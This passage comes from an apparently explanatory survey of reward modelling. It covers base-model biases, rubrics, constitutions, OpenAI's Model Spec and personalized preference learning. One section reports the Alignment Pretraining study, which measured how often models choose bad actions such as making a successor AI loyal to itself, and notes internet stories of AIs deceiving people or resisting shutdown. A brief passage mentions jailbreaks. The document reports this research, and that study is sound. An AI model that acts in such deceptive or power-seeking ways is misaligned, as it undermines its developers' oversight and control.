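The regularizer is an obvious possible cause, because it keeps GRM's representation close to what the base model needs for writing text, and so may preserve the base model's leanings along with its knowledge. But Christian and colleagues call this only conceivable, because they compared models that were already trained. The GRM models had trained on a different mixture of datasets and in two stages, and no matching pair had gone through the same training without the regularizer. Testing the explanation would require training both base models on the same 632,000 comparisons, once with α at zero and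 once with α above zero, to see whether the gap differs. The existing result shows that a lot of preference data does not guarantee that two base models will converge, but it leaves open whether GRM's better generalization comes with stronger inherited values.

### Longer answers and larger models

Few people use a chatbot mainly to get one-word answers to questions about the greatest thing ever, and raters rarely compare such answers. A reward model therefore has little besides its base model to rely on when it scores them. This should make an inherited bias easiest to find in one-word answers, but the size of the gap there may overstate the bias's effect on ordinary answers.

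The 2025 token-search study used an automated search to find high-scoring answers of several lengths, including two and nine tokens, and these showed the same qualitative patterns. Fein and colleagues found that five high-quality reward models were biased towards the styles of particular language models. This suggests that something similar may happen with full-length answers, but it doesn't show that the bias began in pretraining. Nobody has yet measured how often an inherited preference for agency or communion changes which of two realistic answers scores higher.

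The controlled runs used only models with 2 or 3 billion parameters. This is less of a concern because the reward models from RewardBench went up to 27 billion and the comparison of chat models up to 70 billion, with larger gaps at larger sizes. The controlled runs also used LoRA, a training method that adds small adjustments to a network and leaves its original weights unchanged. Training all the weights might erase more of the base model's influence.

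Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, reached a similar conclusion by studying chatbots with a test designed for people. A friend has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The speaker picks one of eight remarks, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". In a theory of polite speech from cognitive science, each remark has a total value:

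value = w₁ × how informative it is + w₂ × how good it makes the friend feel + w₃ × how well it projects the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to show

The theory assumes that speakers choose remarks by the Boltzmann formula. Murthy and colleagues collected chatbots' choices and inferred the weights from them, which makes this IRL with a language model as the demonstrator.

They trained chatbots in eight ways, combining two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two feedback datasets and two training methods. The weights moved most in the first quarter of training. After that, the starting model still mattered. Qwen gave more weight to being informative, and Llama gave more to the impression it made. As expected, UltraFeedback, which emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions, increased the weight on being informative, while a dataset that emphasizes harmlessness increased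 the weight on the friend's feelings. These effects shifted both models' profiles but didn't make them converge.

The theory also estimates the balance a speaker wants to project, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. With DPO, Qwen quickly went to almost 1 while Llama stayed more balanced. With PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a chatbot on scores from a reward model, however, all four combinations of model and dataset ended up near 0.7. The PPO runs all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which may explain why their results were similar. ArmoRM is built on Llama 3 and was one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested, so a shared reward model can reduce differences between chatbots while passing on its own base model's leanings.

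Murthy and colleagues trained for only one pass through each dataset, and ArmoRM had been trained partly on the same two datasets. Their starting models were also chat versions that had already had some preference training. The study therefore shows that the starting point persists, but not how much of it comes from pretraining.

### Changing the text a model learns from

If a base model is a prior, developers can try to improve it before collecting any feedback. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this by changing the text about AI that language models were trained on. They studied what they call the alignment prior, the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model produces when prompted to play a particular character, such as an AI assistant. The internet contains many stories and warnings about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down,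 and a model that learns what AI assistants are like from this text may behave the same way.

The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and removed most discussion of AI from the data for another. For the other two, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave either badly or well. Other language models generated nearly 15 million of these documents, in forms ranging from news articles to film plots.

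They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model, before any training to be an assistant, picked the bad action. The documents covered the situations in the first group of scenarios but not those in the second.

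| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The improvement in the last column is more convincing, because the model had read no documents about those scenarios. Adding bad examples had no effect in that column.

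Tice and colleagues next put all four models through the same assistant training, which included 270,000 preference comparisons. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still picked the bad action 34% of the time in the first group of scenarios, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with added documents about good behaviour. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining gave much of the same benefit, with a rate of 15.2% after assistant training, compared with 13.2% when ten times as many were spread through the whole of pretraining. The added documents lowered average performance on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

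These results are encouraging, but the effect's persistence through assistant training is weaker evidence than it looks. The safety examples in that training were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests and covered little about deception or seizing power, so they had little chance to override the prior. Tice and colleagues also couldn't repeat each run with different random seeds, and the models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting well over a long task.

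Surprisingly, after assistant training, the model trained on text about bad behaviour picked bad actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Perhaps a clear representation of bad behaviour makes a model easier to train away from it. If so, a base model's starting behaviour is an incomplete guide to how good a prior it is, because what it can learn from later feedback also depends on its representations. This may also help explain why filtering had less effect than adding good examples, many of which describe an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it.

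Whoever chooses the pretraining text also chooses whose values shape the prior. In this case, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety, and other language models wrote the documents. The resulting prior reflects what people who write about AI safety consider good behaviour, as these models interpret it. Few people would object to an AI that doesn't deceive its developers, but the same method could promote freedom over love, or the reverse. Tice and colleagues say that deciding which values to promote is an important open problem outside the scope of their work.

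They also tested chatbots rather than reward models. Nobody has yet built reward models on two of these base models, trained them on identical comparisons, and checked whether the one pretrained on text about well-behaved AI gives higher scores to honest answers.

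## Writing the criteria down as rubrics and principles

The text used for pretraining shapes a reward model indirectly, and nobody can read the resulting values off the network's weights. A developer can instead write down what a good answer should do. A rubric is a list of such criteria. A judge, usually a language model, checks an answer against each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

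r(x, y) = Σ w_j × c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and w_j is the weight of criterion j. The value c_j is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets criterion j and 0 if not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *Rubrics as Rewards* to train chatbots on medical and scientific questions.

A rubric is a strong structural assumption. An ordinary reward model can use any of the thousands of numbers that represent a response, while a rubric with seven criteria has only seven weights. If whoever writes the rubric fixes those weights, only how to judge each criterion is left to learn. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that comparisons alone don't show which quality decided a choice. With a rubric, the writer decides which qualities can count, and every other quality gets a weight of exactly zero, much like the inputs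 that the robot learner deleted.

### One list of criteria, two winners

One of the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues published is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

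Suppose answer A works through the formula with the patient's figures and recommends all 780 units, without mentioning any risk. Answer B does no calculation but recommends 150 units and explains why treatment should start with a partial correction. The published rubric gives each criterion a numerical weight. For training with the formula above, the researchers used different weights, based on whether a criterion was essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

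| Criterion | Numerical weight | Category weight | Met by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | 1.0 | A |
| Recommends about 150 units | 5 | 1.0 | B |
| Explains the partial correction | 4 | 0.7 | B |
| Shows the steps | 3 | 0.7 | A |
| Uses the patient's data | 3 | 0.7 | A |
| Links the test result to the need for caution | 2 | 0.3 | Neither |
| Pitfall: leaves out the risk of overcorrection | −1 if it does | 0.9 if it doesn't | A leaves it out |
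| **Total for A** | **10** | **2.4** | |
| **Total for B** | **9** | **2.6** | |

The dangerous answer scores higher than the safe one under the numerical weights but lower under the category weights. If the rubric had only the two essential criteria, the two answers would tie.

Answer A does well partly because three criteria reward the same calculation. *CDRRM* (2026) describes such overlap as a common fault in rubrics written by language models. A weighted sum also lets good arithmetic make up for a dangerous dose. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead tells its judge to start with the most important rule it can check objectively, such as a word limit, so breaking that rule can decide the comparison.

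Developers can also learn the weights from people's choices, using the criteria as features in a Bradley–Terry model. Estimating seven weights takes far fewer comparisons than estimating thousands, but different sets of weights can still fit the choices equally well. For example, if every answer that recommends the safe dose also explains why, the data determine only the sum of the weights on those two criteria.

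### From one constitution to a rubric for every question

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model compare pairs of answers using written principles, such as choosing the less harmful one. They then trained an ordinary preference model on those choices. The principles shaped the training labels, but the preference model's scores could still depend on any feature of the text.

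*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) built the criteria into the reward function. A language model scored each answer on features such as factuality and readability, and logistic regression fitted the feature weights to human comparisons. These reward models were more robust than ordinary ones when the researchers used them to pick the highest-scoring answer from many.

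Both methods applied general criteria to every question. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a fixed list, which included being concise and containing correct information, but it did worse than rubrics written for each question. They attribute this to generic criteria leaving out what a particular question requires. A judge can't learn from "contains correct information" that 780 units is too much. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), researchers now use rubrics to train language models on many tasks where no program can check the answer. They also use rubrics on tasks where a program can check it, to penalize bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

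### Against an ordinary preference model

Many comparisons between written criteria and ordinary preference models also change the base model or the training data. The fairest test comes from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced DeepSeek's reward model DeepSeek-GRM. The model reads a question and the candidate answers, writes its own principles for judging them, then critiques the answers and scores each one from 1 to 10. During training, it earns 1 point if it gives the highest score to the answer labeled best in the data, and loses 1 point if it doesn't.

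For comparison, the researchers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model from the same base model, Gemma 2 27B, on as much of the same data as a Bradley–Terry model could use. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each reward model picked the right answer. PPE has two parts, one based on people's votes and the other on answers that a program can check.

| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry | DeepSeek-GRM |
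|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| PPE, people's votes | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 |

DeepSeek-GRM's small lead depends on the choice of benchmarks. Without RMB, the Bradley–Terry model would be ahead by two points. DeepSeek-GRM can also benefit from repeated attempts, because it can write different principles each time it judges an answer, whereas the Bradley–Terry model always gives the same score. Adding up the scores from 32 attempts raised DeepSeek-GRM's average to 71.0%, and using a second reward model to select the more trustworthy attempts raised it to 72.8%. The second model gives a single score without written criteria, so the best system combined written principles with a model that doesn't use them.

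The Bradley–Terry model's advantage at predicting votes may be part of a pattern. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), a rubric-based judge built on Qwen3 8B scored 73.5% on a test of people's preferences, compared with 79.6% for a strong reward model without rubrics. The gap may arise because people care about qualities that nobody wrote down. It may also arise because they respond to length and formatting, which a good rubric would leave out. A test that counts agreement with votes can't distinguish these explanations.

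*OpenRubrics* trained one copy of Qwen3 8B to write rubrics and another to judge answers with them, then used the pair to choose preferred answers for training a smaller Qwen chatbot. The chatbot scored 79.5% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 76.0% when an ordinary Skywork reward model chose the answers. The gain was smaller on general chat quality, where the averages across two tests were 48.6% with the rubrics and 47.9% with Skywork.

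### Where written criteria help

Another result in *OpenRubrics* shows the same pattern more clearly. A commercial language model judged ten sets of answer pairs, with and without rubrics written by another model. The rubrics raised its average accuracy from 64.9% to 71.3%. Almost half of this gain came from one test of precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. On a test of ordinary chat, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.6%.

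Rubrics work well for precise instructions because the request already contains the criteria. One prompt was for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two judges without rubrics chose an answer that was more detailed but too long. A judge whose rubric listed the limit as a hard rule chose the shorter answer. Ordinary chat has fewer explicit requirements, so more depends on whether the rubric's author correctly guessed what people care about.

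Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics on subjects that require expertise. They trained Qwen2.5 7B separately on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o mini used them to judge Qwen's responses. In the main baseline, the same judge gave each response an overall rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric, so the experiment doesn't show whether rubrics beat a trained preference model.

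The rubrics improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The smaller gain is better evidence that the chatbot learned something general, because GPQA-Diamond has fixed correct answers and a format unlike the training questions. The HealthBench gain is less impressive because that benchmark grades answers with rubrics, as the training did, and the same model judged both.

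The most successful version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating, instead of adding up the criteria. This avoids mistakes caused by badly chosen weights, as in the acidosis example, but the judge can again reward an answer for something that isn't in the rubric, and nobody can see how it balanced the criteria.

### Removing criteria and changing their author

Gunjal and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that separates the value of a rubric from the value of the information used to write it. They trained the chatbot on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

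| What the judge had besides the question and the response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone improved the judge about two-thirds as much as the best rubric did. The paper calls the 0.3-point gap between 31.7% and 32.0% significant, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Rubrics that a model wrote with a reference answer worked about as well as those people wrote, so the reference answer seems to matter more than who writes the rubric.

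The researchers then removed parts of the rubrics. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls did not change the score, perhaps because language models are poor at predicting which mistakes a chatbot will make. Removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important raised the score to 38.8%. But differences of one or two points may be noise, since what seems to be the same set-up scored 35.9% in one table and 37.2% in another. Weights seem to matter little on average, though they can decide particular cases, such as the choice between 780 units and 150.

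DeepSeek-GRM also did worse without its written principles. Its average fell from 69.9% to 67.5%, below that of the Bradley–Terry model. But asking a language model for principles doesn't automatically help. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with its own. When Liu, Wang and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, accuracy rose to 77.8%. This shows that useful principles exist, but they needed the correct answers to select them, so it doesn't show that a model can recognize them.

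*C2* (2026) deals with bad rubrics by training the judge on both helpful and misleading rubrics, starting from 5,000 comparisons. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it matched the accuracy of a more ordinary judge that used rubrics from a model four times as large.

### Whose criteria they are

Doctors wrote the HealthBench rubrics, but language models wrote most of the others. The criteria in *OpenRubrics* came from existing preference data, and for the science and medical questions, two older reward models had chosen the preferred answers. The rubrics may therefore present those reward models' inherited biases as legitimate criteria. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may contain biases from the underlying models and data, especially on subjective or culturally sensitive matters.

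*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to draw a chatbot's principles from the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution, then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution.

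The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's more often described behaviour to avoid.

The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. In a test of stereotypes, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse. The models expressed similar political views, which may come more from pretraining than from either constitution.

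This is good evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable, but the public's control was limited. All the participants were American. The researchers removed duplicate and unsuitable statements and reworded others for training. They also left out statements that divided the participants, so the constitution mostly contains what people already agreed on and offers less guidance on disputed questions, where it matters most whose values a chatbot follows.

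### Recovering principles from choices

People's choices can also reveal principles they would not propose in a public consultation. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of comparisons and has a language model suggest principles that might explain them. It groups similar suggestions, then keeps the ones that best help a language model reproduce the original choices. One intended use is to expose raters' biases.

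*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for such patterns in seven preference datasets. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while raters in two other datasets disliked them. Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. A reward model trained on those votes could learn to prefer toxic answers to refusals, a principle no developer would write into a constitution. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance.

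A recovered principle is only one possible explanation of the data. "Prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the more accurate answer" would both reproduce all 20 choices in the length-and-accuracy example. The way researchers ask for principles influences which one they get. *OpenRubrics* instructs a language model to identify the universal principle of good communication, reasoning or teaching that explains why one answer beat another. If a rater chose an answer because it was flattering, the model can't easily give that reason, and might instead write that a response should engage warmly with the user. The rubric would still pass the researchers' filter, which checks only whether a judge using it makes the same choice as the rater.

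Even an accurate list of principles doesn't show which ones to keep. Movva and colleagues treated the votes for toxic answers as mistakes to correct, and most developers would agree. But this is a normative assumption, because the data don't show which votes were mistakes. The decision to leave the jokes alone is also a normative assumption.

### Rules, values and judgement

Written criteria make these assumptions easier to challenge. A doctor who has never trained a neural network can read the acidosis rubric and object that it gives too much credit for arithmetic. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, partly for this reason. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company wants more people to be able to understand AI and help shape it.

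But readers can easily miss what a list leaves out. The acidosis rubric has no criterion about potassium, which bicarbonate can lower dangerously, so an answer that recommends monitoring it would score no higher. A preference model trained on doctors' choices might learn to reward that advice even if nobody had thought to make it a criterion.

The judge also has to interpret each criterion. OpenAI's alignment blog describes how the company checks the rubrics it uses to measure whether models follow the Model Spec. Staff write sample responses, people label each one as compliant or not, and an automated grader applies the rubric. When the grader's verdict differs from the human label, a reviewer decides whether the fault is in the rubric, the grader's interpretation of it or the label. This can catch a badly worded criterion, but only if someone writes a sample response that exposes the problem.

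In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: its models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies the change on the grounds that, as increasingly capable models take more consequential actions, they will face more situations their instructions don't cover. They therefore need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and models should now adapt their style to each person's preferences.

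The revised Spec also limits that judgement. It warns, in passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated. But a model that privately decides what someone really wants risks paternalism. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction of regret as the user's decision. Applied to Nora, this means mentioning the harm from cake and then serving her whichever snack she chooses. The Spec leaves it to her to decide whether her taste for cake is a value or a mistake. Leaving that decision to her is itself a normative assumption, though one many people would accept.

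Replacing detailed rules with broad values reduces the risk of leaving something out, but it makes the result depend more on how the model interprets words such as "care". OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on writing such documents and identified eight open problems.

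Examples can help explain what a value means, but Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to help in difficult cases. The five values often conflict, and a model learns nothing about how to balance them from an example in which all five favour the same answer. The same problem arises when the preferred answer in every comparison is both longer and more accurate. A more useful example would set two values against each other, such as a case where an honest answer would hurt someone who is already upset. Giving an answer would then require choosing between honesty and care, and some of the Spec's readers would disagree with the choice.

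## Borrowing from what other people prefer

People who disagree about how to balance honesty and care could each have their own reward function. But a new user might compare only four or five pairs of answers, which is far too few to train a reward model. A learner can compensate by assuming that the new user resembles earlier ones. In this approach, which statisticians call a hierarchical prior, the learner first estimates how preferences vary across a population, then uses that distribution as the prior for each new person.

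### Four ratings against a population

Suppose a developer wants to know how much each user likes jokes in a chatbot's answers, with positive numbers for liking them and negative numbers for disliking them. Earlier users had a mean of +1 and a variance of 0.25, so most of them fell between 0 and 2. Iris, a new user, gives ratings that average −1, and each rating has a noise variance of 1. If both distributions are Gaussian, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average, where n is the number of ratings:

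estimate = (1/0.25 × 1 + n × (−1)) / (1/0.25 + n) = (4 − n) / (4 + n)

The population mean has as much weight as four of Iris's own ratings. After 4 ratings the estimate is 0, as if she didn't care about jokes. It reaches −0.6 after 16 ratings and −0.9 only after 76. This pull towards the population mean is called shrinkage.

The table compares the typical error (root mean squared error) for Iris, if her true value is −1, with the error for someone whose true value equals the population mean.

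| Ratings | Anyone, using only their own ratings | Average person, with the prior | Iris, with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

With four ratings, the prior halves the error for the average person and doubles it for Iris. If the population follows this bell curve, that trade-off is a good one, because the prior helps about 92% of people and only about one in 16,000 is as far from the mean as Iris.

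But suppose that 95% of users are at +1 and 5% are at −1, like Iris. This population has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.19, so a learner that summarized it with a bell curve would end up with nearly the same prior as before and would misjudge one user in twenty. A learner whose prior included both groups could identify Iris's group with 99% confidence from only her first four ratings. So most of the harm to Iris comes from the shape of the prior, and borrowing from other people could even help her if some of them were like her.

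### One reward model for everyone

A single reward model for all users is the extreme case of zero population variance, where everyone gets the same estimate no matter how many ratings they give. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) points out that when a majority and a minority disagree, this misrepresents the minority more, and the minority's error grows with the size of the majority. Suppose the majority picks the answer with a joke 90% of the time and the minority picks it 10% of the time. If the majority makes up 80% of users, the pooled rate is 74%, which is wrong by 16 percentage points for the majority and 64 for the minority. If the majority makes up 95%, the errors are 4 and 76 points.

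With more than two options, the result can differ from majority rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, hidden context. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count. This voting rule, which also ranked the tax answers by their total wins, scores each option by its average chance of being preferred to another.

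Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and three possible answers benefit the two groups as follows.

| Answer | Benefit to high-income students | Benefit to low-income students | Average benefit | Borda count |
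|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 90% |
| Interview tips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| Pell Grant information | 0 | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The grant information does the most good on average but comes last, because 80% of users prefer each of the other answers to it. If it were worth 200 to low-income students instead of 20, every comparison would still come out the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if each person always picks the option they like more, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such data. They also show that the two rankings agree when people's deviations from the average follow the same pattern for every option.

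The Borda count can also favour a minority. Suppose 60% of users rank a brief answer first, a detailed one second and one full of jargon last, while the other 40% rank them detailed, jargon, brief. The detailed answer beats the jargon every time and the brief answer 40% of the time, so its Borda count is the average, 70%. The brief answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its count is 60%. The detailed answer wins, although most users prefer the brief one. If the developers had left the jargon out of the comparisons, the brief answer would have won.

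This gives raters a reason to lie. If the majority claimed to prefer jargon to the detailed answer, the detailed answer's Borda count would fall to 40% and the brief answer would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive is a known weakness of the Borda count, though they didn't test whether raters act on it.

They propose estimating a range of rewards for each answer to reveal where hidden context matters. They tested this on a dataset in which people compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no labels showing which. Many jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, exploit the conflict between these two goals. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only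 from 68% to 66%. This method can detect that people disagree about an answer, but it can't predict which answer Iris would choose.

### Summarizing a person in a few numbers

An influential early method for predicting individual choices was variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. One network, the encoder, reads a few of a person's comparisons and produces a bell curve over z, a short list of numbers that summarizes the person. The reward model then scores each answer using z as an extra input. Training maximizes:

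log P(the person's choices | z) − β × KL divergence of the bell curve for z from a standard one

The second term produces shrinkage because it keeps z near the centre of the prior unless the comparisons provide evidence for a different value. A neural network turns z into rewards, so a bell curve over z can still produce separate clusters of reward functions. In principle, VPL could therefore represent a small group of people who dislike jokes.

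The language experiments used simulated users. In one dataset, two kinds of user agreed about the best and worst pets but disagreed about the two in between. A single reward model was right 94.9% of the time overall but only 63.3% of the time when the users disagreed, while VPL was right every time. In a harder dataset, each user cared about one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and VPL had to identify it from a handful of comparisons, which Poddar and colleagues liken to a survey of two to eight questions. With two kinds of user, VPL was right 74.8% of the time and a single model 49.8%. With four, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. These results exaggerate VPL's advantage in ordinary use, because the researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, and a single model could get little right on the rest.

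VPL can also fail without any obvious sign. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the reward model sometimes learns to ignore z, which turns VPL back into a single reward model for everyone. They tested for this by reversing all of a user's choices, which should flip the sign of the summary. The sign flipped with one Llama model as the base, but with a larger one the summary stayed almost the same. They suggest that noisy feedback makes z unreliable, while a powerful reward model can fit most of the choices from the text alone. Training the encoder to produce opposite summaries for opposite choices made the problem less common and improved predictions.

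### Mixing a few shared reward functions

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a simpler structure. Their method learns a small set of shared reward functions, R₁ to R_B, and gives each person i a set of weights:

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 × R₁(x, y) + … + w_iB × R_B(x, y)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A table of every person's reward for every answer would then have low rank, much like the table of changing rewards in Shehab and colleagues' work. For a new person, the shared functions stay fixed and the learner fits only the weights, which takes few comparisons.

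The tests of LoRe used three datasets. In PersonalLLM, each user is simulated by a mixture of ten existing reward models. The Reddit data come from paid workers who compared summaries of posts, and PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers by people in 75 countries. The table shows accuracy for people whose data were not used to learn the shared functions. The PersonalLLM results are for the setting with the most varied users, and the Reddit results are for the setting with more training data.

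| Dataset | Comparisons per new person | Single reward model | VPL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

The PRISM result is the most impressive because the people are real and four comparisons is a realistic number to ask for. The PersonalLLM result is weaker evidence because its users were mixtures of a few reward functions, exactly as LoRe assumes. On both datasets of real people, VPL did worse than not personalizing at all.

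The gain on Reddit was probably small because the workers largely agreed, which left little for personalization to improve. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the five most active workers and found that a majority vote matched each worker's own choices 81% to 87% of the time.

LoRe puts a hard limit on how unusual the preferences it represents can be. Suppose two shared reward functions give jokes weights of 0.5 and 1.5. Every mixture of them has a weight between those values, so the learner can't estimate Iris's weight as lower than 0.5, even after a thousand comparisons. With the Gaussian prior, the learner was slow to detect her dislike of jokes, but it eventually did. LoRe can represent people like her only if at least one shared function penalizes jokes, and it will learn such a function only if enough of the earlier users disliked them. The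 paper reports averages over people, so it doesn't show how well LoRe worked for those with unusual preferences.

### Putting the comparisons in the prompt

A reward model can also adapt to new preferences without fitting anything for each person. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a reward model, ICRM, to compare two new answers according to the preferences shown by example comparisons in its prompt. It gives each answer a reward and a confidence score. The rewards and confidence scores of both answers define a Beta distribution over the probability that one is preferred to the other. The mean of this distribution is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and the confidence scores control how narrow the distribution is.

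Training adds a penalty for moving away from a uniform prior, under which every probability is equally likely. This prior acts like two imaginary votes, one for each answer. The penalty's weight is λ/N, where N is the number of examples, so it matters less as examples accumulate. The best prediction for the recorded pick works out at:

(1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

With λ = 0.1, the value the researchers chose, this is 92% with one example and 99% with eight. The uniform prior favours neither answer, but ICRM still borrows from other people's preferences, because it learned from a general collection of preference data how to interpret the examples.

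On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, ICRM's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2% without examples, so on common preferences the examples mostly made up for ICRM's lower starting accuracy. The benefit of examples is clearer when preferences change. When the researchers reversed the labels in two datasets about safety and honesty, so that the examples favoured the worse answers, ICRM followed the reversed preference up to 89% of the time.

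ICRM could also follow a mixture of original and reversed preferences. The researchers reversed anywhere from none to all of the examples and measured how often ICRM followed the reversed preference on moral dilemmas. With 64 examples, this rate differed from the share of reversed examples by an average of 7.6 percentage points. In a similar test on safety data with 32 examples, the average gap was 10 points with the penalty and 25 without it, so the prior accounted for much of the accuracy.

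These tests show that ICRM can move far from common preferences, which is what someone like Iris needs. But the examples came from datasets and subject areas, not from individual people, so ICRM's accuracy for any one person is still unmeasured.

### How unusual users fare

Accuracy can be high on average but low for a minority of users. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports results for the majority and the minority separately. In its version of PersonalLLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support among other users. In a second dataset, DSP, the paper assigns each user one of five preference types. Three of these types, each with 5% of users, form the minority.

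They compared a single reward model with VPL and two other personalized methods, GPO and P-RLHF. GPO trains a separate network to predict a person's choices from examples. P-RLHF learns a list of numbers for each user and adds it to the reward model's input.

| Method | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
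| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
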